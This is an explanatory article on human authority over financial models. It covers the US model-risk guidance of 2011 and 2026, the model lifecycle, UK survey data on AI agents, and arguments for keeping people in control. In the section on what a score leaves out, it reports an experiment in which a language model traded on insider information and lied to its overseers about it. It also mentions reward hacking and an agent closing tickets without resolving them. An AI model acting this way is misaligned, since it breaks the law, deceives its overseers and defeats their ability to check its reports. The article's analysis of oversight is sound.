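# Human control over financial models: who decides which are used, reviewed or retired

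## What financial models do and where people decide

Banks, insurers and investment funds use models to estimate things they cannot observe directly, such as how likely a borrower is to default or how much a portfolio might lose tomorrow. Staff or software then act on the estimate by granting a loan, setting capital aside, buying or selling. Human control over financial models concerns the higher-level decisions to put a model into use, check it while it runs, and retire it when it no longer serves its purpose. These decisions may fall to a manager, a committee or a supervisor (the public authority that oversees a financial firm). Software can also do much of this work, and a recurring question is how much of it people should keep for themselves.

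### What counts as a model

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank supervisors replaced guidance for US banks that had been in place since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into numerical estimates. Because an estimate can be badly wrong even when the code runs as its programmers intended, the tests that suffice for ordinary software are not enough for a model.

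A credit score is the most familiar example. The lender starts with records of past loans: what it knew about each borrower at the time (income, debts, missed payments) and whether the borrower repaid. A statistical method then finds the weights that best separate the people who repaid from the people who did not. In logistic regression, a long-established method for this, the estimated probability of default is

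p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + … ,

where the x's are facts about the applicant and the b's are the weights. An applicant with z = −3 has an estimated probability of about 4.7%; at z = −2 it is about 12%. The lender may rescale p into a three-digit score. Either way the number is only an estimate. Whether 12% is too risky to lend at is a choice that the lender makes by setting a cut-off.

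Value at risk (VaR) is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. A bank can calculate it by applying the market moves from each of the past 500 trading days to its current portfolio and ranking the 500 results. The sixth-largest loss is the VaR at the 1% level, because only five of the 500 results are worse. If that loss is $10 million, the bank should expect to lose more than $10 million on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year, but VaR doesn't show how much more.

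Only some trading algorithms count as models. The US agencies' definition excludes simple arithmetic, as well as rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A program that sells 1,000 shares every minute until none are left is therefore not a model, but a program that estimates how far its orders will push the price down, and sizes them accordingly, contains one. Both programs can lose a lot of money quickly, so a firm that monitors only its models will miss some of its dangerous software. The April guidance also left out generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) and agentic AI (systems that carry out actions by themselves).

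### How a sound model does harm

Model risk is the possibility of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve's definition is narrower because it covers only adverse financial consequences. If a bank wrongly refuses someone a mortgage, the harm to that person may never appear in the bank's accounts.

The second half of the definition is misuse. The Federal Reserve says that a fundamentally sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high model risk if people misapply it. Suppose the VaR figure above is calculated flawlessly. A treasurer who reads $10 million as the most the bank can lose in a day, and keeps only that much in reserve, has still made a serious mistake, because on one of those two or three days a year the loss may be $40 million. Or suppose a lender fits a credit model to salaried employees, tests it thoroughly on them, and then uses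 it to score freelancers. The model hasn't changed, but the tests don't show that it works for freelancers. When a model is extended to a new use, the Federal Reserve advises analysing that use and the controls around it.

A model's risk depends on how a bank uses it as well as on the model itself. The Federal Reserve separates what is inherent in the model (its assumptions, complexity and data quality) from its "materiality", which combines exposure (how much business depends on the output) and purpose (what the bank uses the output for). The more material the model, the more rigorous the oversight should be. The same model can be trivial in one bank and critical in another. Risks also add up across models, because several that share data or an assumption can fail at the same time.

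### The life of a model

Suppose a bank receives 50,000 applications a year for personal loans, or about 200 each working day. It scores them with a machine-learning model, which means that software finds the patterns in past data instead of a developer specifying them. For each applicant, the model estimates the probability of default within two years. The bank lends if the estimate is below 8% and otherwise refuses.

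Such a model begins as a proposal. The head of consumer lending believes that the bank's older scorecard turns away too many people who would have repaid, and she writes that a replacement would be used for unsecured loans to people with a regular salary. The Federal Reserve recommends a clear statement of purpose at this point to keep development in line with the intended use. The statement also lets people tell later if the bank has begun to use the model for something else.

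During development, analysts choose which years of past loans to use, what counts as a default, and which facts about applicants to leave out. The Federal Reserve stresses that the developer's judgement shapes the inputs, assumptions and method, so development is not purely technical. The analysts then test the model on loans they did not use to fit it, including loans from a later period.

In validation, an expert who can be objective checks whether the model works and where its limits lie. The validator examines the design and compares the model's estimates with what borrowers did. This normally happens before the model is first used. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may use a model sooner if it has an urgent business need, in which case the bank should explain the model's limits to the people concerned and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

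An authorized person or committee then approves the model for a stated use, perhaps with conditions. The bank records it in its model inventory, a register of models with their uses and status, and names a model owner, the person answerable for its development, use and performance.

Monitoring starts once the model is in use. It means regularly measuring whether the model still performs as expected, for example whether about 5% of the applicants with an estimated default probability near 5% did default. The invented bank has to wait two years for the full answer, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have defaulted.

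If the true figure turns out to be 9%, the bank has to recalibrate the model, rebuild it, or apply an overlay, which is a correction people make to a model's output when they think the model is wrong. After a large change, the model should go back to validation. Eventually the bank retires the model, which means a planned removal of the model, its code, its data feeds and everything that has come to depend on it. By then the finance department may well be using its estimates to forecast losses.

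Definitions of a model's lifecycle vary. The Federal Reserve's runs from development through validation to ongoing monitoring. The International Actuarial Association's starts earlier, with the business objective and an assessment of the proposed use, and ends with a retirement process. It also includes training users, which matters a good deal if much of the risk comes from misuse.

### Two kinds of decision

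The loan model example involves two kinds of decision. A loan officer makes a decision about an output when she accepts, changes or rejects a single result, for example by overruling one applicant's score. Approving the model, restricting it to salaried borrowers or withdrawing it is a decision about the model itself, which a committee makes. The invented bank faces 50,000 decisions about outputs every year and perhaps a handful about the model.

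The usual terms for human oversight were developed to describe control over outputs and actions. A human in the loop reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can intervene. If a loan officer spent ten minutes reviewing each of the 50,000 applications, the bank would need more than 8,300 hours of work a year, or about five full-time staff. A person on the loop might instead look at a daily summary and open a few dozen files. No one could approve each order from a trading algorithm that sends orders every few milliseconds.

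*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) adds a third term to these, human in command, for arrangements in which people keep ultimate authority over a system's objectives. Exercising that authority comes close to making a decision about a model. But the paper's example, a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's safety predictions in a clinical trial, is hard to distinguish from a human in the loop.

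A firm can automate the decisions it uses a model for without automating decisions about the model itself, or the reverse. Suppose the invented bank lets software approve or refuse all 50,000 applications and no employee ever opens a file. People may still make every decision about the model, having chosen it, set the 8% cut-off, read the monitoring reports each quarter and kept the power to withdraw the model.

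In the reverse arrangement, loan officers read every score and sign every loan, but a scheduled program chooses the model. Each month it refits the model to the latest repayment data, compares the new version with the old one on a set of test loans, and installs whichever does better. The bank can truthfully say that a person makes each lending decision, but no person chose the model the officers rely on, and the officers may not know that it has changed. The bank could put a person in the loop for model changes too, by requiring a signature before each new version goes live, or on the loop, by having someone watch the replacements and reverse a bad one.

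Autonomy is often described on a single scale. The Mills Review, carried out for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), uses one on which people move from "operators", who use AI for defined tasks, to "observers", who monitor systems that act continuously within set boundaries. According to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, the review predicts that finance will move along this scale rapidly. Such a scale is useful for outputs and actions, but a firm's position on it doesn't show who set the boundaries or chose the system.

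### How much financial firms automate

The newest official survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), run jointly with the FCA and published on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that answered use AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The rise is less certain than these figures suggest because the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between surveys, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions. The results also describe only the participating firms, not the whole sector.

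It is harder to establish how much of this use involves decisions made without a person. The regulators asked firms detailed questions about AI agents, and 105 completed the full survey. DIGIT reports that 80% of these firms use agents to support decisions, 46% have agents that can execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% have agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% (about two firms) have broadly autonomous agents that start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time. A firm can be in more than one of these groups.

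The law firm Lewis Silkin takes the figures as a sign of caution, writing in *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) that most agents recommend while people decide and execute. That fairly describes the typical agent, but the share of firms in which software acts without anyone's approval could be higher than 2%. Nearly half of the firms have agents that execute actions within fixed rules, and these agents may well do so without anyone approving each action.

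So far, agents seem to do fairly low-stakes work. Productivity and coding agents are the most common types, and 16% of firms use agents for automated messages to customers. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expect agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. These figures leave out models like the one in the invented bank. It is not an agent, because it only produces an estimate and ordinary software applies the cut-off. A lender could therefore automate all its refusals this way and correctly report that it has no autonomous agents.

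The available figures on automated decisions across all kinds of AI are older. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covered 118 firms. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reported that 55% of those firms' AI use cases involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. The 2026 figure is also 2%, but it is a share of firms rather than use cases, so the match does not show that the level of autonomy stayed the same.

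Other samples show much lower adoption. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) reports that only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI in early 2025. The earlier date explains some of the gap from 86%, and the kind of firm that answers a regulator's survey presumably explains more. HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%* reports that researchers who surveyed Hong Kong's industry between January and July 2026 found agentic AI in use at 13% of financial institutions, with another 56% planning to use it. Part of the gap between 13% and the UK's 80% may be due to whether a coding assistant counts as an agent.

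Among the firms that completed the UK survey, 94% have firm-wide AI policies and 84% have a central governance or model-risk forum, Lewis Silkin reports. Human approval and review are widespread before deployment, but oversight is less common afterwards. According to DIGIT, only around half of the firms reported ongoing monitoring, and only around half reported periodic review.

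## The argument for leaving these decisions to people, and the objections

Patchy monitoring matters much more if people should be making these decisions. Supervisors tend to assume they should. Sanjay Malhotra, governor of the Reserve Bank of India, takes that view, as reported in *Human oversight will remain critical even as banks embrace AI* (Kelkar, 2026). Marlene Amstad of FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, wants a human in the loop for every significant intervention by a supervisor, because such decisions "must remain explainable and accountable" (quoted in Resch, *Financial regulators need to build ethics into their AI systems*).

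Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada come closer to giving reasons. World Commerce Review's *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* reprints six questions they would ask before a financial authority hands a task to AI, including whether people can give the AI clear objectives, whether anyone can attribute responsibility for its mistakes, and whether those mistakes would be catastrophic. The argument for human authority over models draws on similar concerns and has five premises:

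1. Someone must be answerable for a model, and an authority can sanction only people and firms.
2. Whether a model is fit for use depends on aims and tolerances that its own score does not contain.
3. A system should not be the sole judge of its own performance, because it can do well on the measure and badly on the aim.
4. People may know of a change in law, product or market that is not yet in the data.
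5. Similar models can fail together, so someone must be able to stop one against its own recommendation.

The premises are independent of one another, and some are a good deal stronger than others.

### Someone to answer for the model

Financial regulation works largely because people want to keep their money, jobs and licences, and software has no such motives. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, argue that rewards and punishments are ineffective with AI systems. Supervisors already find it hard to align a trader's interests with society's, and now they must also influence the trader's software through the trader. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, draw a similar conclusion from the economics of delegation. Incentive pay cannot align a system that has no interests,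 so the remaining options are to monitor it and build in limits on what it can do.

Courts can still hold the firm responsible. In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), the practitioners Aldridge and Krawciw cite a tribunal that held Air Canada liable for its chatbot.

One could object that developers punish software all the time. They can subtract a fine from the score that a trading program is trained to maximise, and the program will learn to avoid whatever triggers the fine. But a person has to choose the size of the fine. If a breach earns $5 million and the fine is $1 million, the program will learn to commit the breach.

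A more serious difficulty is that answerability doesn't require a person to choose the model. A court could hold a bank liable for a model that another program selected, much as the tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot. But liability gives the bank a reason to do better, and to do so it needs someone with the power to change or withdraw the model. The premise therefore supports giving people that power, but offers little basis for deciding how often they should use it.

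### What a score leaves out

Suppose the invented bank has two candidate models for its 50,000 loan applications. The cautious one would approve 30,000 applicants, of whom 3% default. The more generous one would approve 34,000, of whom 3.4% default, so the bank gains 3,744 borrowers who repay and 256 who do not. If a repaid loan earns $300 and a default costs $4,000, the bank makes about $99,000 more with the generous model. If a default costs $5,000, the bank makes about $157,000 less with it. A bank that is short of capital may prefer the cautious model in either case, because many defaults tend to come at once in a recession.

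The bank could write all of this into the score, with penalties for defaults, for bad years, and perhaps for refusing people who would have repaid. A calculation would then select the model, but the penalties people chose would determine the result. People would also leave something out of the score. Darapaneni and colleagues call this the specification gap, and give the example of an agent that is told to resolve customers' tickets quickly and closes them without resolving them.

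Aldridge and Krawciw cite work by Fuster and colleagues (2022) on US mortgages, in which a machine-learning model produced wider disparities in credit outcomes between racial and ethnic groups than the traditional model it replaced. This happened mainly because the new model was more flexible in finding statistical patterns. A bank that compared the two models only on how well they predicted default would not have seen the disparities widen.

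The same gap between what is measured and what is wanted is the reason for not letting a system judge itself. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system finds an unintended way to score well. Danielsson and Uthemann describe an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues (2024), who told a language model to maximise profits and obey securities law. The model was given private information, traded on it illegally and then lied to its overseers about doing so. It would have scored well if judged on profit or on its own account of what it had done. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) recommends ignoring such accounts altogether and relying on records that the surrounding infrastructure captures as the system acts.

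None of this shows that the judge must be human. A second program, with different data and a different objective, might catch a cheating model faster than any committee. But someone then has to decide whether the second program works well. Darapaneni and colleagues compare this to the question in corporate governance of who monitors the monitor, and they want at least one check in any chain of agents to use an independent source. The premise therefore establishes a need for independence, and people are needed where the chain of checks has to end.

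### What the data do not yet show

If a government announced that lenders could no longer sue over unpaid personal loans, a bank's head of consumer lending would see at once that borrowers might behave differently. The bank's loan model, which analysts fitted to repayments under the old law, would score each applicant as it did before, and the bank might need two years of new repayments to measure the difference.

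Danielsson and Uthemann argue more broadly that every financial crisis has unique circumstances, so the data that would reveal the next one do not exist until it is too late. They expect firms to trust AI with harder and harder tasks because it did well on easy ones, and so to depend on it most in a crisis, when it is least reliable. They call this "wrong-way risk", the term for a risk that grows with a firm's exposure to it.

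That is a good reason to distrust a model in a crisis, but a weaker reason to trust people. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that the authorities also missed the vulnerabilities behind the 2008 crisis, partly because nobody had collected the necessary data. They conclude only that AI has no intrinsic advantage over human supervisors here. Language models can now read a new statute as soon as it appears, which further reduces people's advantage. This leaves the modest claim that staff sometimes know something specific that a particular model cannot take into account, and should be able to restrict the model when they do.

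### Models that fail together

Suppose ten banks each use a credit model that goes badly wrong on one day in a hundred. If the models fail independently, the chance that at least five are wrong on the same day is roughly one in 40 million. If all ten banks use the same model, the chance is one in a hundred. The shared model is no worse than the separate ones, and a bank that tested its own copy would find nothing unusual.

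Real markets lie between these extremes. Danielsson and Uthemann expect most institutions to buy AI from a handful of vendors, producing a "risk monoculture" in which firms with different aims reach similar decisions. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, shows mathematically that a shared model creates a risk that adding more users cannot dilute. Something similar happened before modern AI, in August 2007, when forced selling by one or more large quantitative funds pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds held, and losses spread among firms with no formal connection. Aldridge and Krawciw cite that episode as a precedent. In their own simulation of two trading agents, which used synthetic data, crowding raised the risk of joint losses from 39.2% to 79.3%.

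In such a sell-off, each model's recommendation may be correct for the firm that uses it. The first bank to sell gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt, so asking the model whether to stop selling doesn't help. The bank's managers face the same incentive, so the premise supports leaving the decision to a public authority rather than the firm. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, accepts part of that responsibility in *Agents of change* (2026), telling a central banking forum that "it's on us" to keep the next technology surprise from becoming a test of financial stability.

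Nagaraj and Lee also give a reason to doubt the value of a power to stop a model. They argue that monitoring and intervention cannot substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible. This follows from their assumption that review cannot intercept an irreversible action, and their numbers are illustrative. But where the assumption holds, as it might for a payment that no one can recall, the useful decision comes earlier, when people choose whether to put the model into use and how many firms should depend on it.

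### Speed and competition

Danielsson and Uthemann supply much of the case for human authority and much of the case against relying on it. They expect AI to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours, and say that human experts cannot effectively oversee a system operating at machine speed. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), the LSE research group to which both belong, describes AI engines that take in market and competitor data within seconds and adjust their positions. Danielsson and Uthemann call it "naïve" to think that keeping humans in the loop is enough. Keeping them there may even do harm in a crisis, because a bank's AI has more reason to sell early if it predicts a slow rescue.

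One proposal is for central banks to set up lending facilities that open automatically when market indicators reach a set level. Central bankers would still have to choose the indicators and trigger levels, what collateral to accept, and how far to discount its value. They would do this in calm conditions, with months to think. A firm can likewise decide in advance that a trading model stops at a loss of $5 million and let software enforce the limit in milliseconds. People can therefore choose which models run and within what limits, even when events move too fast for them to approve each action. At that speed, a committee that meets once a month cannot be the only means of stopping a model.

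Competition may weaken even well-designed oversight. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that firms that take people out of the loop gain an advantage. In an earlier paper, *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), they predicted that AI would take over high-level functions "by stealth", even at authorities that prefer to adopt it cautiously. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, describes the same pressure, because companies can save the cost of human supervisors by moving to full autonomy.

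Most of those savings come from decisions about outputs. The invented bank could save the work of about five full-time staff by no longer having loan officers review every file, but only a few meetings a year by removing the committee that approves its models. Waiting for the committee also delays what the bank could earn from a better model, so competition will put some pressure on banks to cut back approvals too. That pressure is a reason to impose the same approval requirement on every competitor.

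### Bonuses and fixed rules

The head of consumer lending earns a larger bonus when the bank lends more, and the new model would let it lend more, so she is hardly a neutral judge of the model. People with full control of a portfolio can also do enormous damage without an algorithm. One of Aldridge and Krawciw's case studies is a $45 billion fund, run at its managers' discretion, that collapsed when it had to sell holdings to reduce its borrowing.

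Handing the choice to software does not remove the conflict of interest created by a manager's bonus, because someone still has to set the program's objective. A manager who is paid for volume will be tempted to set one that rewards volume, and the program will then pursue it without the embarrassment or fear of prosecution that might restrain her. A better remedy is to give the decision, or at least a veto, to someone whose pay does not depend on the model. The conflict of interest bears on which people should decide, and the US guidance already calls for a validator who can be objective.

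Fixed rules are a more attractive alternative. Suppose the bank resolves to withdraw its loan model if more than 8% of the applicants it rated as having a 5% chance of default go on to default. The figure reaches 8.3% in a record quarter for lending. A committee with discretion will hear that the sample is small, that one bad region explains the excess, and that a replacement will be ready by spring. These claims may be true, but the committee would probably hear them even if they were false. Software that enforces the limit would withdraw the model regardless. Danielsson and Uthemann's automatic facilities have a further advantage, because a commitment that everyone can see in advance may remove the reason to panic.

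But a rule can respond only to what its author thought to measure. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves say it is almost axiomatic that crises emerge where supervisors are not patrolling, which is as much a problem for fixed triggers as for AI. Rules also produce false alarms. A bank can keep most of the benefit of rules by having software restrict a model as soon as it crosses a limit, and allowing only a person, giving written reasons, to lift the restriction. People can also restrict a model when no limit has been crossed, without having to justify it.

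### The moral crumple zone

A person who formally approves a model may have very little control over it. Madeleine Clare Elish studied accidents in complex automated systems and how the media covered them. Her paper *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) introduced that term for cases in which people wrongly hold someone responsible for an action over which that person had limited control. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

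A bank could make a loan officer take the blame for a model she has little power to check. It could give her 200 scored applications a day, or a little over two minutes each in an eight-hour shift, and require her to sign every one. She cannot see how the model works, and her manager asks for an explanation whenever she disagrees with it. If the model turns out to have refused thousands of people unfairly, the bank can point to her signatures. The same could happen to a committee member who has an afternoon to approve a vendor's model and no authority to demand the vendor's test results. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* warns that supervising humans can face liability when something goes wrong, and that review becomes impractical when AI agents make many decisions in succession.

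As an objection to nominal oversight, this seems to me unanswerable in its own terms.

This objection counts against human authority only where the person has no real authority. It suggests that real authority requires that the person be able to say no, have the time and information to decide, and not suffer for refusing. A firm that cannot provide those conditions should not ask the person to sign off.

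*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* proposes to eliminate the crumple zone by placing responsibility entirely on the humans who configure a system's operating parameters. It also recommends strict liability, which means liability without proof of fault, so that a firm cannot escape liability by pointing to an agent's autonomous reasoning. Strict liability for the firm removes much of the incentive to find a scapegoat. Holding whoever configures the system responsible is riskier, because that person may be a junior engineer who typed in a threshold her manager had chosen, which would put her in the crumple zone. Rules that make named senior managers responsible are meant to avoid this by starting from the people who hold the power.

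### Thousands of models

Large banks can have far more models than any committee can understand. If a bank has 3,000 models and its committee meets for three hours a month, reviewing every model once a year leaves 43 seconds for each. Reviewing only the most important 5% leaves about 14 minutes for each, which is still not long for a model used to set the bank's capital.

The usual reply is to scrutinize the most important models most closely, as the Federal Reserve's guidance does with its concept of materiality. The committee decides on a few dozen models, individual managers decide on the rest, and validators do the detailed work in advance. This is sensible, but it makes sorting the models an important decision. A model wrongly placed in the lowest tier may get no real scrutiny, and 2,000 minor models that share a data source can together pose a major risk.

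Darapaneni and colleagues observe that an organisation with more actions than its reviewers can check must either buy more review capacity or accept the resulting loss. A bank with too many models to review has the same options, but it can also use fewer models. If no one with the necessary knowledge has time to decide whether a model should be in use, the bank has a reason not to use it.

### Setting delegation by formula

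Some researchers would replace a yes-or-no decision about AI with a calculation of how much weight to give it. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, combines an AI system's recommendation with one from an established process that the organisation has independently validated:

executed decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. If the AI recommends holding 60% of a fund in shares, the reference process recommends 40%, and α is 0.25, the fund holds 45%.

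To set α, Dixon first measures how dangerous it would be to act on current beliefs about the market. The measure is Belief-at-Risk:

BaR = H × (1 + D) × C

H is the uncertainty of the beliefs, on a scale from 0 to 1. D measures how sharply the beliefs have just shifted, and C is the expected loss under them. Suppose the market is either calm or stressed, and stress would cost the fund 20%. While the probability of stress stays at 10%, H is 0.47, D is 0 and C is 0.02, so BaR is about 0.009. If the probability then jumps to 50%, H rises to 1, D to 0.51 and C to 0.10, and BaR rises about sixteenfold to 0.15.

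The full method chooses α to maximise expected returns over time, minus penalties for operational risk, for relying on the AI when BaR is high, for departing from the reference process, and for the cost of intervening. A simplified version for a single period, with only the BaR and departure penalties, gives

α = (G − λ × BaR) / (2 × δ × d²)

with any result below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearest limit. G is the expected gain from following the AI fully, d is the gap between the two recommendations, and λ and δ set the strength of the penalties. Let G be 0.01, d be 0.2 and δ be 0.15. With λ at 0.1, the AI gets a weight of 0.76 in the calm period and none after the jump. With λ at 0.05, it gets 0.79 in the calm period and still has a weight of 0.20 after the jump.

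Market data can't determine the right λ, because λ expresses how much uncertainty the fund is willing to bear. Dixon says these parameters are managerial choices about risk appetite. When he raised the BaR penalty from 0.5 to 2.5 in a replay of historical market data, the AI's average weight fell from 0.746 to 0.539, although its outputs were unchanged. People still have to choose the penalties and the reference process, and decide whether to use the formula.

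Its results are mixed. In simulations of an AI that starts to fail, the worst fall in the portfolio's value averaged 34.8% when the AI had full control, 12.5% under the formula and 11.8% under the reference process alone. In the historical replay, the formula lost most of the benefit of a reliable AI. Its Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) was 0.393, against 1.556 for the AI alone. Dixon wanted to test whether authority changes with the quality of the evidence, and it did. In one historical test, though, better evidence raised the AI's weight from 0.262 to 0.761 while the Sharpe ratio fell from 1.540 to −0.077. A firm would want to understand why before adopting the method.

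The AI's stated confidence has no direct effect on its weight. When Dixon varied the confidence figure and held the evidence fixed, the weight did not change. This is useful because a system cannot gain authority merely by reporting high confidence.

Darapaneni and colleagues offer a simpler formula for the share of an agent's actions to leave unreviewed. It balances the cost of a review against the harm from an unreviewed mistake and the tendency of mistakes to spread. If a review costs $10, and mistakes spread at the rate the authors assume, the formula leaves 78% of actions unreviewed when the expected harm is $3 but only 8% when it is $8. The result depends heavily on quantities that the authors say no one has estimated.

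### Authority over models and approval of outputs

The argument supports giving people the power to decide which models a firm uses, for what purpose and within what limits, and to withdraw a model whatever its score. Under this argument, they do not have to approve the model's outputs. The invented bank could satisfy all five premises even if software decided every application, provided that the people in charge of the model understood it, set its limits with the bank's aims in mind, received independent evidence of its performance, and could switch it off.

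Requiring a person to approve individual outputs needs its own justification. A loan officer may know that an applicant's employer is about to close, or a payment may be impossible to reverse. The law may also require a person's involvement. Darapaneni and colleagues read Article 22 of the EU's data-protection regulation as ruling out unreviewed decisions that have legal effects on someone. Reasons like these apply only to some outputs, so a firm has to decide which ones, and that decision is part of the authority over the model.

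## How guidance divides authority inside a bank

To keep its models under human control, a bank has to decide which people have authority over them. At the invented bank, analysts develop the loan model, a validator checks it and a committee approves it. The head of consumer lending is the model owner, and the loan officers are its users, because they act on its estimates. The board of directors decides how much model risk the bank as a whole should carry, and internal audit checks whether everyone else has followed the bank's policies.

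Supervisors publish guidance on how to divide this work. It describes what they regard as good practice and is not law, but their examiners (the staff who inspect banks) consider it when they judge a bank. The consequences of ignoring it vary by country.

### The American guidance of 2011

For fifteen years the main American text was *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers usually call SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Their earlier guidance had concentrated on validation, whereas this text also covered development, use and governance. It is no longer in force, but much of the vocabulary that banks and foreign supervisors use still comes from it.

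Its guiding principle was effective challenge, defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. This depends on incentives, competence and influence. The details are in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the version that a third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted in 2017.

Suppose the analysts fitted the loan model only to years of low unemployment. The validator will notice only if she knows enough about credit models to check for it. She is more likely to report it if she works apart from the developers and the bank pays her for thorough reviews, not quick approvals. Her report will change something only if she or her manager has the authority and rank to insist. A practical sign of influence, the FDIC suggests, is a record of cases where validation led the bank to change a model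 or how it uses one. If validators have reviewed 200 models in three years and the bank has changed none of them, either the models are remarkably good or the bank is ignoring its validators.

The agencies did not want to leave this work to a model's users, who are less likely to question a result that benefits them. If the loan model rejects too many applicants, the head of consumer lending will complain within weeks because her lending falls. If it accepts too many, she has good reason to keep quiet until borrowers default. A bank that relied on her complaints would correct only the first kind of error.

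The 2011 guidance separated ownership from control. Model owners had to make sure that their models were properly developed and used, and that they had been validated and approved. Risk-control staff managed validation and had the authority to restrict a model's use. They could also temporarily exempt a model from the usual validation procedures, subject to safeguards such as a deadline for finishing the work.

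The board was ultimately responsible for the system but normally delegated running it to senior management, which wrote the policies, assigned competent staff and had to act promptly when something went wrong. The board had to make sure that the bank's model risk, including the combined risk of all its models, stayed within its tolerance. Internal audit assessed whether the whole arrangement worked. Auditors who had helped to validate models could not take part, since they would have been assessing their own work.

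Even this fairly detailed text didn't name anyone to approve a model, though it called for an approval process. It also had little on retirement. The inventory had to list recently retired models and state how long the bank expected each model to remain valid, and monitoring had to show whether a model needed replacing. But the text gave nobody the job of deciding to retire a model. The closest it came was giving control staff the power to restrict a model's use.

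### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the handbook booklet its examiners had used for model risk and the 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

The agencies expect the new text to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks whose models are unusually numerous and complex, or whose business goes beyond traditional community banking. When the FDIC adopted the 2011 guidance, it set the threshold at $1 billion, with a similar exception for smaller banks that relied heavily on models.

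The Federal Reserve's new guidance keeps the concept of effective challenge but words it slightly differently. The Fed now looks for expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. It no longer advises linking validators' pay to the quality of their reviews, although the new text still mentions conflicts of interest between the groups that develop and validate models.

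The Federal Reserve also writes that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review, not on how a bank organises its risk management. Under the 2011 guidance, independence was already "not an end in itself" and was judged by what validators did and what resulted. The main change is that the guidance no longer includes the general rule that validators should not have developed the model, should not use it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. The invented bank could now put its validator in the consumer lending department, as long as her reviews were rigorous and she was independent enough to stay objective. She might not stay objective for long if the head of consumer lending decided her bonus.

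The guidance also no longer sets a minimum of one review a year for every model. A bank can now set the timing of reviews according to what each model is for, how it works and how often it changes.

In the new guidance, the Federal Reserve recommends that a bank identify the individuals responsible for key activities, from development to monitoring, and lets the bank choose them. The guidance gives no duties to the board, senior management or a model owner. Internal audit has a role only if a bank includes it in its model risk management. A board still has a general duty to oversee the bank's risks, because that duty never came from this guidance. But examiners no longer have a detailed description of what a board should know and do about models.

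The guidance no longer mentions retiring models. The inventory it describes now covers models under development or in use, but not those the bank has recently retired. For a model that no longer performs well, the Federal Reserve mentions overlays, adjustment, recalibration and redevelopment, but not withdrawal. Banks will still retire models, if only because a redeveloped model usually replaces an old one, but their supervisors offer no advice on who should decide or what record to keep.

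The new text contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. A footnote allows for action when poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices". If the invented bank kept no model inventory, for example, an examiner could not object simply because the guidance describes one. She would have to show that the bank was managing its models so badly that it had broken a law or was behaving unsafely.

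The invented bank's loan model falls within the new guidance, which covers machine learning as well as traditional statistics. The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because they consider such systems novel and fast-changing, and they expect banks to use their own risk-management practices to decide how to control them. The OCC announced in April that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including these systems.

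The table below compares the two American texts. "Not covered" means that a text gives the role no specific part in that decision.

| Role | Putting a model into use | Reviewing it in use | Taking it out of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 2011: builds, tests and documents it. 2026: builds it and may test it with users. | 2011: may do some validation work if an independent party reviews it. 2026: not covered. | 2011 and 2026: not covered. |
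| Model owner | 2011: makes sure that validation and approval take place. 2026: not covered. | 2011: answers for use and performance. 2026: not covered. | 2011 and 2026: not covered. |
| User | 2011 and 2026: contributes knowledge of the business and questions assumptions. | 2011: gives feedback, which may be one-sided. 2026: gives feedback and watches performance. | 2011 and 2026: not covered. |
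| Validator | 2011 and 2026: checks the model, normally before first use. | 2011: reviews it at least once a year. 2026: reviews it at intervals that suit the model. | 2011: may find that it needs replacing. 2026: not covered. |
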